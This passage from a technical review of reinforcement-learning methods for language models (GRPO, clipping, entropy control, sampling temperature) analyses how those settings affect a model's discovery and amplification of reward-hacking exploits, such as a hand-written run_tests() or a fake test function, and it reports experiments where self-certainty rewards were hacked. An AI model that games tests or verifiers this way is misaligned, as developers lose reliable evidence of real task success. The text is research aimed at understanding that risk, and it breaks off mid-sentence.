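These differences are small, and GRPO doesn't always reduce coverage. When Ba and colleagues trained a reasoning model on harder mathematics, average pass@32 on competition problems was 77.4% for the base model, 78.0% after GRPO and 78.9% after evolution strategies. GRPO had the highest pass@1, at 52.9%, compared with 49.9% for evolution strategies.

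*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 128 attempts per problem. On grade-school mathematics, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. On three harder benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies gained 84 problems and lost 24, while the version trained with reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of the problems lost to reinforcement learning, the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

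Hayes and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies preserve coverage because they favor weights that still score well after small random changes, but their evidence for this is indirect. For the larger models, they used published reinforcement-learning checkpoints, so differences in the training recipes may account for part of the gap.

### Lucky guesses, contamination and the choice of k

When k is large, a model can score well by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts and an over 99.9% chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that at k = 8,192, a base model scored 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and a ProRL model scored 83.3%, but this difference may have little to do with reasoning.

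Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution's reasoning several times. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up as the number of samples per problem grew if only final answers were checked, but the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of samples up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct.

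Contamination can also favor the base model, which may recall a solution from its training data given enough attempts. The 2025 AIME took place after the Qwen model's training data ended, so recall can't explain the results there. On two older benchmarks, the base model solved most problems within a few attempts and the benefit of training was less clear. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether those problems were easy or the model had already seen them.

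Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems it solved, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. They saw the same crossing in programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, though an exploit could still pass them.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing a large k with a reliability threshold. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. In the earlier example with problems A and B, the base model covers both at a threshold of 1% but neither at 50%, while the trained model covers only A at both thresholds. High thresholds are useful when dependable answers are the goal, but low thresholds matter more for finding exploits, because training can begin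 to reinforce an exploit after a single rewarded sample.

### Rare behaviors and exploits

The comparisons of base and trained models above count correct answers, and none reports pass@k for exploits. The same estimator would work for a particular exploit if c were the number of answers that used it. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the exploit was becoming easier or harder to sample before the model first earned a reward for it.

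The results for correct answers suggest that a behavior training never reinforces may become harder to sample, whether or not developers want that behavior. If the probability of an exploit fell from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand before the model discovered it, the chance of seeing it in a batch of 256 rollouts would fall from 23% to 2.5%. A setting that preserved coverage could prevent that drop, both for exploits and for rare honest solutions.

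Coverage of individual problems may underestimate how easily a model finds an exploit. A correct solution usually works for only one problem, but a hand-written run_tests() can earn the reward on any problem with the same loophole. A model could stop producing the exploit on most problems and still find it on the rest. Evaluations can also miss rare exploits. If an exploit doesn't appear in 1,024 independent samples, its probability per sample could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is high enough for it to appear often during training.

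Once the model does sample an exploit, a high pass rate gives it an advantage over honest solutions that sometimes fail. Wen and colleagues prove, for large groups, that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning passes more often than flawed reasoning. If α and β are those two pass rates, p_c is the share of answers with correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of correct reasoning is

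(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

If an exploit always passes, honest attempts pass 80% of the time, and all the other answers use the exploit, α − β is −0.2. Honest reasoning then has a negative advantage under the formula, so training favors the exploit. In the two-stage account, such an exploit would be the rare method with the better reward, so it could start to spread late in training, after honest accuracy had stopped improving.

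## Clip-higher and entropy regularization

When GRPO makes several updates on the same rollouts, its clipping rule speeds up the fall in entropy, because it mostly limits how much the probability of unlikely, rewarded tokens can rise. Clip-higher loosens that limit. Other methods add an entropy bonus to the objective, weaken the updates that lower entropy most, or change the advantages of tokens that the model chose when it was uncertain. The experiments on these methods measured entropy and accuracy but not exploits, so any effect on reward hacking can only be inferred from the update rules.

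### The clipped objective

Training often splits a batch of rollouts into several parts and updates the model once on each part. After the first update, the current model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. The objective measures this difference at each token with the ratio

ρ = p_new / p_old

where p_old is the token's probability when the model sampled it and p_new is its current probability. For a token with advantage A, the objective is

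min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A]

The clip function returns ρ if it lies between the two limits and the nearer limit if it doesn't. The original GRPO uses the same value for both ε_low and ε_high, and 0.2 is a common choice. A larger value loosens the limit.

If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1 + ε_high, then stays flat. The gradient there is zero, so the batch stops raising the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once ρ falls below 1 − ε_low, and the batch stops lowering the token's probability.

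Because the limit applies to a ratio, it is much stricter for unlikely tokens. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε_high at 0.2, the first token stops receiving an upward push once its probability reaches 0.012. The limit never affects the second token, because its cutoff would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Clip-higher raises only ε_high. DAPO sets it to 0.28, which moves the first token's cutoff to 0.0128.

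The same change in logit also changes a likely token's probability by a smaller proportion. If an update raises one token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, a token with probability 0.01 rises to about 0.0122, just past the clipping limit. A token with probability 0.9 rises to 0.917, a ratio of only 1.02.

These small differences can add up because each new batch starts again from a ratio of 1. Suppose a single token begins an exploit and every batch raises its probability exactly to the limit. Raising that probability from 0.01 to above 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 0.2 and 16 with a limit of 0.28. Clip-higher could therefore let training amplify an exploit faster, but only if the updates are large enough to reach the limit. It does not directly make an exploit more likely before the verifier has rewarded it.

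Real runs would not follow this schedule exactly, because clipping removes the token's gradient but does not cap its probability. The update that crosses the limit can overshoot it. The probability can also keep rising afterwards, because of optimizer momentum and because updates on other tokens change shared weights.

Clipping has no effect when each batch is used for a single update, because the current model is the one that generated the rollouts and every ratio is therefore 1. DeepSeek trained its original GRPO model this way, so a higher upper limit would have changed nothing. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, so clipping can affect the last 15.

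### What clip-higher added in DAPO

DAPO reports that entropy fell quickly with plain GRPO and that the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. The tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggests that the limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. Raising it to 0.28 kept entropy higher. The researchers left the lower limit at 0.2 because they expected a looser one to push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

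*DAPO* then reports the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME as the developers added one change after another:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + drop groups that all pass or all fail | 50% |

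Clip-higher added two points and the last change added eight. Each row includes all the changes above it, so adding the changes in a different order could have produced different gains. The contest has only 30 problems, although the developers averaged the scores of 32 answers to each.

The same experiments showed that rising entropy can be a bad sign. GRPO normally gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer has little weight, and training barely penalizes long stretches of gibberish or repetition. Entropy and answer length both grew excessively until the developers gave every token equal weight.

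Many later training recipes adopted clip-higher. The UK AI Security Institute used a higher upper clipping limit in reward-hacking runs described in a later section.

### The opposite effects of the two limits

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits the change in entropy into three parts, one from the rewards and one from each clipping limit. Both limits act mostly on unlikely tokens, so the upper limit blocks updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks updates that would have lowered it.

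The proof assumes that at each position a single token has nearly all the probability. This is common in language models. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by training models on random rewards, which, without clipping, should leave entropy unchanged on average. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. In a model with freshly initialized weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

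They also tested a single update with real rewards and AdamW, the optimizer most developers use. Starting from identical copies of a model, they applied neither limit, one of them, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

In full training runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit improved exploration without clearly reducing accuracy. Average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 53.5% when both limits were 0.2, while single-answer accuracy was almost the same (38.2% and 38.0%). Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2%. These are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so the gain from removing the upper limit is better supported than the loss from removing the lower one.

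*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found the same directions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy was about 0.37 before training. The runs made four updates per batch. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
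| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| none | none | 0.067 | 44.9% | 72.0% |

Clip-higher was the only setting that kept entropy from collapsing, and it pushed entropy well above its starting level. Removing both clipping limits had a much weaker effect, probably because this also removed the lower limit's protection for unlikely tokens. Clip-higher has no target entropy, so entropy can keep drifting once it starts to rise.

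The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. With both clipping limits at 0.2, final entropy was 0.118 with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by less than a point from one update to four, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Under clip-higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster instead. The upper limit cannot be the only cause of the collapse, because entropy still fell by two thirds in the run with one update per batch, where clipping is inactive.

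### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds a term to the objective:

J_new = J + cH

where J is the original objective, H is policy entropy and c is a coefficient. Under the tabular model used earlier, the bonus raises the logit of a token with below-average log-probability and lowers the logits of the likeliest tokens. It does so whether or not the verifier rewarded them. A bonus can therefore make an exploit more likely before the model has ever sampled it, which clip-higher cannot do directly.

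An entropy bonus has only a weak effect on very rare tokens, however. It changes a token's logit in proportion to −p(log p + H). With two possible tokens, this is 0.198 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.0069 for one with probability 0.001, nearly 29 times smaller. The bonus therefore mainly helps choices that the model already makes fairly often. Its effect on a one-in-a-thousand exploit could be small even if average entropy rises a lot.

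The bonus also competes with the task reward, since the model can earn it by being uncertain where only one token is right. The coefficient c is hard to choose. In *Revisiting Entropy*, a value of 0.001 reduced the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls the tuning of a fixed coefficient "notoriously brittle".

An adaptive coefficient is meant to solve this by adjusting the bonus to a target entropy δ. The bonus is active only at steps where entropy is below δ. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount after each step below the target and shrinks by the same amount after each step at or above it.

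When *Revisiting Entropy* set the target to the model's entropy before training, entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of plain GRPO, which had levelled off early. The initial drop is a weakness of the method, because the coefficient starts to grow only after entropy has fallen below the target. *Scaling Up RL* found that the adaptive bonus reduced collapse but added another sensitive setting, the target, which needed careful calibration.

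### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to weaken only the updates that their covariance theory blames for the fall in entropy. Both methods give each token t a score

c_t = (log p_t − average log p) × (A_t − average A)

where the averages run over all tokens in the batch. A high score means that a likely token has a high advantage or an unlikely token has a low one. Either update would lower entropy.

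Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a few randomly chosen tokens with high scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the original settings, which limit the choice to scores between 1 and 5 and remove the gradient from 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov keeps the gradient but adds a KL penalty for changes to the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1. In a batch of 4,096 answers with 1,000 tokens each, 0.02% is about 800 of 4 million tokens.

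Clip-Cov probably often works by not penalizing unlikely tokens in failed answers. If entropy is 0.37, the average log-probability is about −0.37, so even a token with probability 1 is only 0.37 above average. In a group where half the rollouts pass, that token scores 0.37 in a passing rollout, well below the threshold of 1, while a token with probability 0.01 in a failing rollout scores about 4.2.

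An unlikely token that begins a rewarded exploit has a below-average log-probability and a positive advantage, so its score is negative and neither method would restrain it. If the model tries the same exploit and fails, the token may score high enough to avoid some or all of the penalty. Both methods could therefore help preserve an exploit through failed attempts, as they would a difficult honest strategy.

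*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model as an agent, reports that Clip-Cov with the original settings limited entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after several other attempts had failed. It also warns that a later default removes 0.1% of tokens and lowers the score threshold to 0.6, so two runs labelled Clip-Cov may differ considerably.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on a mathematics benchmark at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout fails, most groups have zero advantage and few tokens score high enough for Clip-Cov to affect them, so neither the reward nor Clip-Cov can restore the model's accuracy. In the same experiments,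 KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy of any method with the seven-billion-parameter model.

The theory behind the two methods may also be less exact than it first appeared. *Revisiting Entropy* logged the covariance and the change in entropy during training and found only weak correlations between them. It suggests that AdamW may be the cause, because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer.

### An entropy term in the advantage

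*Reasoning with Exploration* adds entropy to the advantage of each token:

A_new = A + min(αH_t, |A| / κ)

Here H_t is the entropy at the token's position, α sets the size of the term, and κ limits it. With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. At a position with an entropy of 1, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. Because κ is 2, the term is at most half the size of the original advantage, so a failed answer never gets a positive advantage.

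Training treats the entropy in the formula, H_t, as a fixed number and computes no gradient through it, so the term does not reward the model for being uncertain. When an uncertain choice leads to a correct answer, the term makes that choice more probable, which usually reduces uncertainty at that position. *Reasoning with Exploration* describes this as an advantage, because the term shrinks as the model grows confident. The paper contrasts the term with an earlier method that rewarded words typical of reasoning, which taught the model to repeat those words without actually reasoning.

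In *Revisiting Entropy*, the entropy term made entropy collapse slightly worse, with a final entropy of 0.017 compared with 0.018 for GRPO. Pass@64 was also slightly lower. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports large gains in pass@k from the same term, but its baseline already included clip-higher. The term may need another method to keep entropy up.

The term would do little for a very rare exploit. In the earlier example of a token that begins an exploit one time in a thousand, it adds only 0.003 to the token's advantage, which is negligible next to the advantage of +3.87 that a lone pass receives in a group of 16.

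### The methods compared on one model

*Revisiting Entropy* tested all these methods with the same model and data, with four updates per batch. Its coding scores come from models trained only on mathematics:

| Method | Final entropy | Math accuracy | Math pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
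| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 70.9% | 11.8% |
| Random removal of positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |

Final entropy varied about thirtyfold, but average math accuracy stayed within 2.5 points. Every method that raised entropy also raised pass@64, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. These differences are too small to rank the methods, particularly because two of the five benchmarks are small AIME contests.

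The random method, a control for Clip-Cov, removed the gradient from the same share of tokens but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Its accuracy was almost identical to Clip-Cov's, so Clip-Cov's way of selecting tokens seems to matter more for entropy and pass@64 than for accuracy.

In two further runs, a model trained only on tokens with positive advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015, while one trained only on tokens with negative advantages ended at 0.884. Both had lower accuracy than GRPO. The difference in entropy agrees with Luo and colleagues' conclusion that high-probability tokens in successful rollouts cause much of the entropy collapse.

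*Revisiting Entropy* turns this into a control method. It multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1, which rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is at or above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 when it is below. Entropy ended at 0.187, and math accuracy was 45.7%, the highest of all the methods tested. While the weight is low, training reinforces successful answers less, so the method would slow the amplification of a newly discovered exploit and of honest solutions equally.

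Higher entropy went with lower coding accuracy in these runs. This pattern may be specific to this setup, since a 2026 comparison with the same base model found the opposite for Clip-Cov, which scored 19.8% on the same coding benchmark, compared with 15.8% for GRPO.

### Raising and lowering entropy during one run

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, where they argue that entropy should be high early in training and lower later. They cite Han Shen's result that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy, so a model whose entropy has collapsed can learn very little from further training. Too much entropy late in a run makes the model's answers unreliable.

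One method controls entropy by making each clipping limit depend on the token's probability. To raise entropy, it loosens the upper limit for unlikely tokens and tightens it for likely ones, whereas clip-higher loosens the upper limit for both. To lower entropy, it loosens the lower limit for unlikely tokens, so that training can suppress them more strongly in failed answers.

Chen and colleagues tested three entropy schedules. The first raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. The second lets entropy fall at the start, raises it before it collapses and then lowers it again. The third switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy drops to 20% of its initial value, and to the entropy-lowering limits when entropy exceeds a ceiling that declines throughout training.

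With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first schedule averaged 56.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for clip-higher, 51.4% for GRPO and 50.4% for an entropy bonus. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the best schedule reached 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for clip-higher and 46.7% for GRPO, so the benefit evidently depends on the starting model. The first schedule worked best when its two phases were equally long.

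If an exploit is rare, a model trained on this kind of schedule would be most likely to discover it in the early phase. The later phase would suppress unlikely tokens in failed answers but would not remove an exploit that the verifier rewards. The exploit might be common by then, and lowering entropy could make the model use it even more consistently.

*GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes which rollouts the model learns from. Before each update, it discards some of the passing rollouts that the model was most likely to write, then adjusts the remaining advantages so that their probability-weighted average is zero. Across three models and ten benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.55 points higher than with GRPO, and entropy at the end of training was more than five times as high.

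A rare exploit would survive this filter because the method discards only likely successes. In the earlier coding example, three honest solutions and one exploit each had an advantage of +1.73. If the method discarded one honest solution and weighted the remaining rollouts equally, the exploit's advantage would rise to about +1.85, and it would compete with two honest solutions instead of three.

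UEC-RL, a unified entropy control method from Wang and colleagues, adds exploration only when no rollout in a group passes. It then draws a larger group for the same prompt at a higher temperature and keeps only the answers that score above average. It also stores successful answers and trains on them again at regular intervals, which brings entropy back down. On seven text benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.6% with UEC-RL, 50.3% with GRPO and 51.9% with KL-Cov. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, UEC-RL beat GRPO by 1.4 points.

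This design saves computation on easy prompts, but it concentrates the search on hard prompts, where honest solutions that could compete with an exploit are likely to be rarest. If the larger group contains one exploit and no honest solution, the method keeps only the exploit. The exploit receives a large advantage and enters the store of successful answers, and training can reinforce it again each time it returns to that store. An honest solution would benefit in the same way, so the result depends on which of the two the model samples first at the higher temperature.

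## Sampling temperature during training

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in the rollouts, so exploits and other rare behaviors should appear sooner in training. The effect is largest for the rarest tokens, but too high a temperature turns long answers into nonsense that no verifier accepts. Several experiments have varied the temperature and measured entropy or accuracy, but no published run appears to have varied it and counted exploits while using a test suite or answer checker as the verifier.

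### How temperature changes a rare token's chance

Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and that the one that begins an exploit has a probability of 0.001. The odds against it are 999 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, which makes them about 19,300 to 1 at 0.7 and 316 to 1 at 1.2. If each of the 256 rollouts in a step faces this choice once, and training has not yet changed the odds, the exploit first appears after the following average waits:

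| Temperature | Chance of the rare token | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00001 | 390 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 76 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 4.4 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.0032 | 1.8 steps |

When one other token has nearly all the probability, sampling at temperature T gives a token with probability p a chance of roughly p^(1/T). A temperature of 1.2 therefore makes a one-in-ten token 1.4 times as likely, a one-in-a-thousand token 3.2 times as likely and a one-in-a-million token 10 times as likely. An entropy bonus, by contrast, pushes a token's logit less as the token gets rarer.

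Many samplers also apply top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.95, the likely token in this example reaches that threshold by itself, so the rare token is never sampled. Samplers usually apply the temperature first, but it would have to exceed 2.3 to bring the likely token below 0.95 and keep the rare one. Otherwise, the rare token can become reachable during training only if updates on other tokens raise its probability.

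Truncation can also hide an exploit from an evaluation. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and Wang and colleagues used the same top-p to evaluate SCOPE-RL. At that top-p, an exploit that depends on the rare token in the example would never appear, however many samples were drawn. A training run without truncation would probably find it within a few steps.

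### High temperature over a long answer

A model samples every token, so a small change in temperature can have a large effect on a whole answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns that high temperatures can lead to nonsensical tokens and hallucinations. This happens because the vocabulary contains many absurd continuations, each extremely unlikely, and a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

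Suppose that 100,000 nonsense tokens each have a probability of one in a billion at every position, or 0.0001 in total. At a temperature of 1.2 their total rises to 0.0032, about 32 times as much. If a single nonsense token ruins an answer, the chances for a 1,000-token answer that also has to include the rare exploit token are:

| Temperature | Exploit token chosen | No nonsense in 1,000 tokens | Working exploit |
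|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 0.100% | 90% | 0.090% |
| 1.1 | 0.187% | 52% | 0.097% |
| 1.2 | 0.316% | 4% | 0.013% |

In this example, working exploits are most common slightly above a temperature of 1, and they are rarer at 1.2 than at 1.0. Real models often recover from a stray token, so the decline would be slower, and the temperature at which working exploits are most common would depend on the model.

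High temperatures may favor exploits that are much shorter than the honest solution. At a temperature of 1.2, a 50-token exploit would still work in 0.27% of attempts, nearly three times as often as at 1.0, while honest solutions of 1,000 tokens would almost disappear. The exploit would also receive a larger advantage because its group would contain fewer honest passes.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* argues that no single temperature suits a whole answer, because the need for exploration changes as the model writes. It recommends exploring early and exploiting late. *Let it Calm* (2025) calls its version of this idea exploratory annealed decoding. In the example, a temperature of 1.2 for the first 50 tokens and 1.0 for the rest would produce a working exploit in 0.25% of attempts if the deciding token came early. This schedule would not help the model find an exploit that began late, such as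 a fake test function written after the solution.

### Different temperatures for sampling and updating

The basic policy-gradient formula assumes that rollouts come from the same distribution that the update changes. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 while computing the update from the model's unscaled probabilities breaks this assumption. The rare token then turns up 3.2 times as often as its unscaled probability implies. If the verifier rewards it, its logit rises about 3.2 times as fast on average as it would at a temperature of 1.

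One solution is to divide the logits by the same temperature in the update, as the open-source training libraries TRL and verl do. The update then trains the distribution that produced the rollouts. Dividing the logits also divides the gradient by 1.2, so the rare token's logit rises about 2.6 times as fast as at a temperature of 1.

Another solution is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by its unscaled probability divided by its probability under the sampler. The rare token's weight is 0.001/0.0032, or about 0.32. This weight offsets the extra samples, so the average push returns to roughly its value at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature would still help the run discover the exploit, but it would no longer directly speed up amplification.

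Clipping can interfere with this correction. If the weight is part of the clipped ratio, the rare token's ratio starts at 0.32, below the usual lower limit of 0.8. Training would then reinforce the token at reduced strength in a successful rollout but would not penalize it in a failed one.

### Temperatures in published recipes

A temperature of 1.0 is a common choice. Wang and colleagues used it for SCOPE-RL's ordinary rollouts, Jin and colleagues made it their default, and Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained with it in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*.

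Three reports from 2025 compared lower and higher sampling temperatures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared 0.6 with 1.0, using 16 rollouts per prompt and an entropy control targeting 0.2. At 0.6, entropy was either extremely low from the start or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled. At 1.0, the model learned more early in training and had more room to improve with further training.

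*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared sampling temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. It measured temperature-adjusted entropy, which is the entropy of the model's output distribution after dividing the logits by the temperature. At 0.6, this entropy began at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2. At 0.85 it rose steadily, and at 1.0 it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22. The paper's rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps adjusted entropy near 0.3. The right temperature therefore depends on the starting model, since a model with a very concentrated output distribution needs a higher temperature to reach the same entropy.

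For coding, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model at sampling temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse results on coding problems. The paper attributes this to the very large space of possible answers in code, which makes exploration more useful when the number of rollouts is limited. It also warns that high temperatures can make entropy explode.

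In the two-token example, a run at temperature 1.0 samples the rare token about 100 times as often as a run at 0.6. A developer who raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 to improve coding scores would also make rare exploits much easier for the model to find.

### Whether a higher temperature prevents entropy collapse

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier findings that a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it. The Skywork runs are consistent with this, since entropy still converged at a temperature of 1.0. Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature in ordinary GRPO and found that entropy declined steadily at every setting, and that the curves differed only slightly.

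A fixed sampling temperature above 1.0 makes samples more varied early in the run, but training can cancel this effect by making the model more certain. For example, if training multiplies every logit by 1.2, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gives the same distribution that the original model had at 1.0. This is a reason to expect a higher temperature to delay the loss of variety.

However, the claim does not always hold. Entropy rose during the AceReason run at a temperature of 0.85, and Nemotron-Cascade warns of exploding entropy, the opposite of a collapse. Recipes also differ in clipping, data and starting model, any of which can change whether entropy rises or falls.

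### Schedules that raise the temperature

A schedule can keep raising the temperature as the model becomes more certain. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares current entropy with the entropy of the first training batch and sets the temperature to bring the sampling distribution's entropy back to that initial level. This method does not use an entropy bonus, which, according to the paper, can add harmful gradients.

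A temperature schedule that restores average entropy may not restore the original token probabilities. If training cut a rare token's probability at temperature 1 from one in a thousand to one in a million, raising the temperature to 2 would bring it back. This would recover the original distribution exactly if training had doubled every logit, but if training had suppressed only this token, it would make nonsense far more common everywhere else.

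*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) instead "reheats" a model by using self-distillation to train the exploratory effect of a higher temperature into its weights, so the extra variety no longer depends on the sampler's setting. If this made an exploit's first token more likely, the exploit would be easier to sample even at a temperature of 1.

Two other methods learn the temperature from rewards. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) calculates how likely each rollout would have been at several candidate temperatures, then favors the temperatures that make above-average rollouts more likely. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a second policy that sets the temperature for each token based on the model's internal state.

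If the verifier accepts an exploit, both methods would count it as a success. A meta-policy could favor a high temperature while the exploit is rare, because the model is then more likely to sample it, and a low temperature once the exploit has become the model's usual answer.

### SCOPE-RL

Wang and colleagues found that adding 64 high-temperature samples to each update raised entropy when the samples passed and made it collapse even faster when they failed. Low-temperature samples had the opposite effects, but the failing ones, which raised entropy, also made the reward collapse.

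High-temperature samples contain more unlikely choices, which raise entropy when training reinforces them and lower it when training penalizes them. In the earlier example with two correct methods, if the temperature rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while the update still uses unscaled probabilities, the drop in entropy from passing answers shrinks by about 11%. The drop from wrong answers grows slightly, so the total drop shrinks by only 3%.

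SCOPE-RL therefore adds only passing samples. Each step draws 4,096 ordinary rollouts at a temperature of 1.0, plus enough extra rollouts to obtain about 64 that pass. The temperature for the extra rollouts is

T = clip(1 + H₀ − H, 0.8, 1.2)

where H is the entropy at the previous step and H₀ is the target. With a target of 0.5, the temperature is 1.2 when entropy is 0.3 or lower, 1.0 when entropy is on target, and 0.8 when it is 0.7 or higher.

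This method kept entropy at several different targets. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.25 | 53.0% |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.50 | 54.8% |
| SCOPE-RL, target 0.75 | 53.5% |
| SCOPE-RL, target 1.00 | 53.1% |

The evidence for a best entropy level is weak because the differences between targets are small and come from single runs. There is much stronger evidence that temperature controls entropy here. Without the temperature adjustment, entropy fell to 0.018 by step 350, and it fell to 0.020 when the extra samples included failures.

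SCOPE-RL also depends on the mismatch between sampling and updating. The extra rollouts come from the scaled distribution, but the update uses unscaled probabilities. When Wang and colleagues corrected the mismatch with importance weights, entropy declined again, whether they put the correction inside the clipped ratio or applied it separately. A change in clipping therefore can't explain the result.

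None of these experiments counted exploits, but SCOPE-RL could reinforce some that ordinary GRPO would not. GRPO does not reinforce an exploit when every other rollout in its group also passes. SCOPE-RL's extra term reinforces any passing sample without comparing it with a group, so an exploit among the extra samples would become more likely even on a prompt that the model otherwise always solves honestly. The effect would be small, because the extra samples make up less than 2% of the total.

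### Temperature sweeps and reward hacking

Jin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. Instead of running test cases, they based the reward on one of four measures of the model's own certainty, so the model could increase its reward by becoming more confident without solving more problems.

At the default temperature of 1.0, all four rewards led to this kind of hacking. Average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, and answers became more repetitive. A comparison run with GRPO and real test cases still produced about 5,300 tokens per answer.

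They then repeated the training at 0.8 and 1.2. Accuracy on a separate set of coding problems rose at first and then fell in every run:

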